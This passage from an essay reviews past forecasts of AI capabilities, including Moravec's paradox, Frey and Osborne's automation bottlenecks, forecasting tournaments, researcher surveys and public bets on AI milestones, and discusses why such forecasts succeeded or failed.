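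Waymo's cars keep to areas the company has prepared for, and staff can advise a car remotely when its software can't resolve a situation. A person with a licence can rent a car in an unfamiliar town and drive off. So machines have learned to drive in traffic, including making left turns, but driving anywhere a person can is a harder task, and whether a list predicted correctly depends on which of the two it named.

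Levy and Murnane may well have been right that nobody could write down all the rules. Engineers avoided the problem by training neural networks on examples of what roads, cyclists and other cars look like and do. Levy and Murnane understood the existing methods well but took them for the only possible ones, as Eliot Hearst had done when he reasoned that search alone would never be enough for chess.

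Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, two researchers at Oxford, used Levy and Murnane's driving example as a warning in *The Future of Employment* (2013). Then they drew up a list of their own. They named three "bottlenecks" that would protect jobs from computers:

- Perception and manipulation, such as handling irregular objects or working in a cramped space.
- Creative intelligence, which covers originality and the fine arts.
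- Social intelligence, which covers negotiating, persuading, noticing how people react, and caring for them.

Perception and manipulation has held up best. Robots can dance and do parkour, but plumbers and cleaners still face little competition from them.

Social intelligence has held up much less well as a human-only category. Frey and Osborne included persuasion in it, but in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more persuasive than elite debaters and professional canvassers, at least in writing. Other parts of the category are safer because they are partly physical. For example, a nurse may have to lift a frightened patient as well as calm him.

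Creative intelligence is the most interesting case because machines can now do part of it. Models produce pictures, songs and new proofs, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that models did badly at a whole research project. They took the main questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model credit. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' versions as they would a conference submission.

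The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. One paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality, its highest mark on any criterion. A bigger problem was the agents' poor judgment about what would make a publishable paper. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and spent less than half their budget. When automated reviewers criticized the work, the agents added caveats instead of trying something better.

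Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew they were reading a machine's work, and stronger models have come out since. But the result suggests that "creative intelligence" was too broad a category to forecast, because a machine can produce a new idea without being able to judge whether it is worth a week's work.

Frey and Osborne also ranked 702 occupations by how likely they were to become automatable. They gave restaurant cooks a 96% chance, and writers and applications software developers about 4% each. Thirteen years later, machines routinely write prose and software, and most restaurants still have cooks. Anyone who used the ranking to guess which kind of work machines would take up next would have guessed wrong. This doesn't refute the percentages, which had no firm deadline and concerned whole occupations, since a developer whose AI writes most of her code still has a job.

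### Moravec's landscape

Hans Moravec's paradox, the pattern behind his 1988 remark about checkers and one-year-olds, at least explains the case of the cooks. Tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been seeing, moving and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make these skills extremely good. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Moravec thought it seems difficult more because people are still bad at it than because the problems themselves are hard. The theory predicts that machines will match people's newest skills first and their oldest last.

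The paradox also explains some of Simon's optimism. According to Rodney Brooks, early researchers thought of intelligence as whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess and proving theorems. When computers made progress on those, many researchers wrongly expected quick progress on vision and common sense.

In 1998, Moravec illustrated the theory by comparing computer performance to a flood rising over a landscape, where the height of each human ability shows how good people are at it. Chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, just above arithmetic, and the high peaks are locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. He expected the water to cover the peaks within half a century, or by about 2048.

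Moravec's forecast was good for a long time. Calculators came before chess computers, and chess computers came long before useful household robots. Machines still can't do most tasks that need human-level hand-eye coordination. Moravec was also more accurate than Levy and Murnane in one respect, because he expected machines to match every human ability eventually, while Levy and Murnane expected driving to stay out of reach.

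Language models did not follow the order Moravec predicted. He put social interaction among the last abilities machines would master, alongside hand-eye coordination, and expected theorem proving to come earlier, with chess. But in 2025 a language model passed for human more often than real people did in Jones and Bergen's test, before AI produced its best-known research proofs. Phones could recognize faces, one of the oldest human skills, years before any machine could write a decent essay. Moravec also grouped locomotion with hand-eye coordination, but a robot that can do a backflip may be unable to tie a shoelace.

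A fair defense of Moravec is that text is only a very small part of social interaction, and that machines still can't calm a toddler at bedtime. But he would have needed to make that distinction before the results were in, because a theory can never be wrong if people split each ability after the fact into a part that machines can do and a part that they can't.

Arvind Narayanan has a more basic objection. He thinks the paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and can't predict which ones will be easy or hard for AI. Adding small numbers is easy for both people and machines, and predicting next year's share prices is hard for both, so neither makes an interesting example. If people discuss only tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, what is easy for people will seem to be hard for machines, even if the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated.

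The number of recorded examples of a skill, and whether a computer can check the result, may be a better guide to the order in which machines learn skills. The internet holds a vast amount of writing and many photographs of faces. A program can check a win at Go or a formal proof. Hardly anyone has recorded what their fingertips feel when they tie a shoelace. This would explain why machines learned language early and still lag at work done by hand. It also fits driving, where companies had to collect their own recordings first.

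Like Moravec's theory, though, this one explains cases that are already known, and there is no reason to trust it until it correctly predicts a new one. It predicts, for instance, that robots will quickly get better at handling objects once companies have collected enough recordings of people doing it. If companies collect those recordings and robots stay clumsy, Moravec's theory will seem more plausible again.

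### Forecasts with probabilities

Most of the forecasts so far were arguments by one or two people. Since about 2021, researchers have also asked groups of forecasters for numerical predictions, whose errors can be measured.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a benchmark of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model then got about 7% right, and a computer science PhD student who took the test scored about 40%. The forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% by mid-2022 and about 52% by mid-2025. Steinhardt thought even that was fast, and wrote that a system that got more than half the answers right would impress him. Google's Minerva model scored 50% in June 2022, about three years earlier than the forecasters expected.

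A larger tournament took place in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions. Others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about all sorts of things. By the time of Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. These are the average probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

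| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters' four misses are better described as one big mistake about how fast language models would improve, because the same better models raised all four results. Multiplying the probabilities they gave for each result gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts, but this would be valid only if the results were independent.

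The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies, so they weren't just cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they actually did. Whether forecasters underestimate progress therefore depends on the technology.

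The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all the settled questions. Taken individually, forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely disasters. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, though the results didn't show that it beat the trend rule.

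The institute now runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

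On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's forecast for the whole year and nearly matched the forecasts of the other two groups. The experts' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, roughly the average since 2019 but much slower than the recent trend.

The same panel disagreed more about later dates. The median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the public by 2037.

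They expect AGI much later. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. Those dates depend on a very demanding definition. The system has to be better than nine out of ten professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

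Some researchers think AGI is already here under an easier definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 survey in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about systems that do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said such a system exists.

### All tasks by 2042, all occupations by 2098

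The research project AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, has accidentally shown how much their forecasts depend on the question. It asks about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when, for any occupation, somebody could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people. Both milestones concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone loses a job.

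Occupations are made up of tasks, so full automation of labour should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply. But according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), researchers in the December 2024 survey gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2042 and full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2098.

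The two dates are 56 years apart, and AI Impacts says it isn't clear why the gap is so large. It was larger in earlier surveys. In the 2023 survey, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports, the dates were 2047 and 2116. In the 2022 survey, they were about a century apart.

One likely reason is that the two questions bring different things to mind. "Every task" is abstract, and a researcher may think of benchmark tasks. In earlier rounds, people answering the question about occupations began by considering particular ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then named one they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon or a priest at work will probably give a later date.

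*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Anthropic, found something similar in the general public. Of American adults, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of American workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current job by then. Both can be true, because a machine could discover a drug and still be unable to repair a roof. But people also know the awkward details of their own job much better than those of a Nobel laureate's. Anthropic's staff were more optimistic, with 91% expecting the discovery and over half expecting AI to be able to do that much of their own job. They have more experience with AI, but also a stake in its success.

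AI Impacts also varies the form of the question, asking some people for the year by which a milestone has a given chance of happening and others for the chance that it will happen by a given year. Someone with consistent beliefs would give matching answers to both, but researchers who ask only one way can't tell how much the form of the question affects the predicted date.

Wording can also mislead people who read the results. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked its panel what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The answers were predicted shares of the panel, which are easy to mistake for probabilities. If everyone expects 25% of the panel to choose "rapid", they may all be certain that "rapid" won't be the most common choice. Critics pointed out the confusion and the institute corrected its report, according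 to the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

The surveys are still useful for comparing answers to the same question over time. The predicted date for machines to be able to do all tasks moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 one, and most of the move came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. But this 19-year shift is only about a third of the gap between the dates researchers give when asked about tasks and when asked about occupations. Only 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and AI Impacts thinks the sample probably contains too few from the leading companies.

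Narrower questions have produced better predictions, though here too the researchers seem to have underestimated the pace of progress. In 2023 they gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to download and fine-tune a language model by itself. By mid-2026, as Kirgis and colleagues describe, developers had a benchmark on which agents do much the same thing, and OpenAI had said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped to train a smaller model.

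### Betting on a list

A bet makes people write down what would change their mind. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan reported that ChatGPT had got a D on his labour economics midterm. Matthew Barnett, who works on forecasting AI, bet him that by January 2029 an AI would get As on at least five of six of his exams. Two months later GPT-4 got an A on the midterm. Caplan then gave it a newer exam, in case it had seen the old answers online, and it got another A. With almost six years left, Caplan, who was proud of never having lost a public bet, said he expected to lose this one.

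Without the bet, Caplan could have explained away the result by saying that his exams reward memory, or that an economist has to do more than answer exam questions. Both are probably true, but neither could change who won the bet. The bet also restricted Barnett, who couldn't claim to have won after one A because the agreement required five.

Gary Marcus made a more ambitious bet in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on policy. They listed ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. Among other things, it has to:

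- follow a new film or novel and explain what is going on;
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert;
- turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form that a computer can check;
- write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and a screenplay worthy of an Oscar;
- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

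Marcus published the list 20 months before GPT-6 Astra came out, so he didn't write it to exclude Astra, though Forrester's accusation might suggest he did. Forrester has a stronger objection, which is that some of the requirements describe superintelligence. Hardly any human could both write a Pulitzer-worthy book and make a Nobel-worthy discovery, so a machine could fail this list and still be more capable than nearly everyone alive.

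The bet is still open. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the video games are within reach, and OpenAI's formal proofs suggest the same for checking mathematics. The prizes are harder to settle, because two people can agree on the term "Pulitzer-calibre" in 2024 and still disagree about whether a particular book qualifies in 2027, just as people could argue about whether Simon and Newell's theorem was "important". Caplan's bet leaves much less to argue about because its exams have a grading scale, but it also covers much less of what people can do.

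Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make forecasts, tried to get both breadth and precision. In 2020 it asked when someone would announce the first "weakly general" AI, and set four tests that a single system must pass:

1. A Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest.
2. At least 90% on Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", you have to know what is too big.
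3. A score as good as the top quarter of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, after training on no more than about ten such exams.
4. Exploring all 24 rooms of the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old Atari game, after less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be unified, so four separate programs bundled together would not meet the definition. It must be able, for example, to explain its answers or talk about the game it is playing.

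The forecasters' median date fell from the early 2040s to about 2028 during the spring of 2022, when several impressive models came out. In July 2026 it was August 2028, so it had hardly changed after four years of very rapid progress. For most of that time, it had stayed a few years away.

This might mean that the tests are harder than they look, but the list is also out of date. The Loebner Prize was last held in 2019. Language models learn from so much of the internet that they have almost certainly read more than ten SAT exams, and developers have no reason to exclude those exams just to meet a forecasting website's conditions. Developers also gain little from testing their best model on a 1980s Atari game when they could show it proving theorems. A system that could pass all four tests might therefore already exist without anyone having tested it under the right conditions. Forecasters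 who put the date in 2028 may be predicting when someone will run those tests.

You could avoid this problem by letting people use common sense to decide when the time comes. The Forecasting Research Institute did so in its 2022 tournament, where one question was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The institute's 2026 question about AGI depends on whether most of the panel agrees. Bostrom can recognize an obviously general machine even if nobody has tried it on *Montezuma's Revenge*. But he and the panelists can also raise their standards as machines improve, so these forecasts are partly about the AI effect. If two forecasters both expect machines to do every office job by 2040, the one who also expects experts to keep finding reasons why that isn't AGI should give a later date for AGI.
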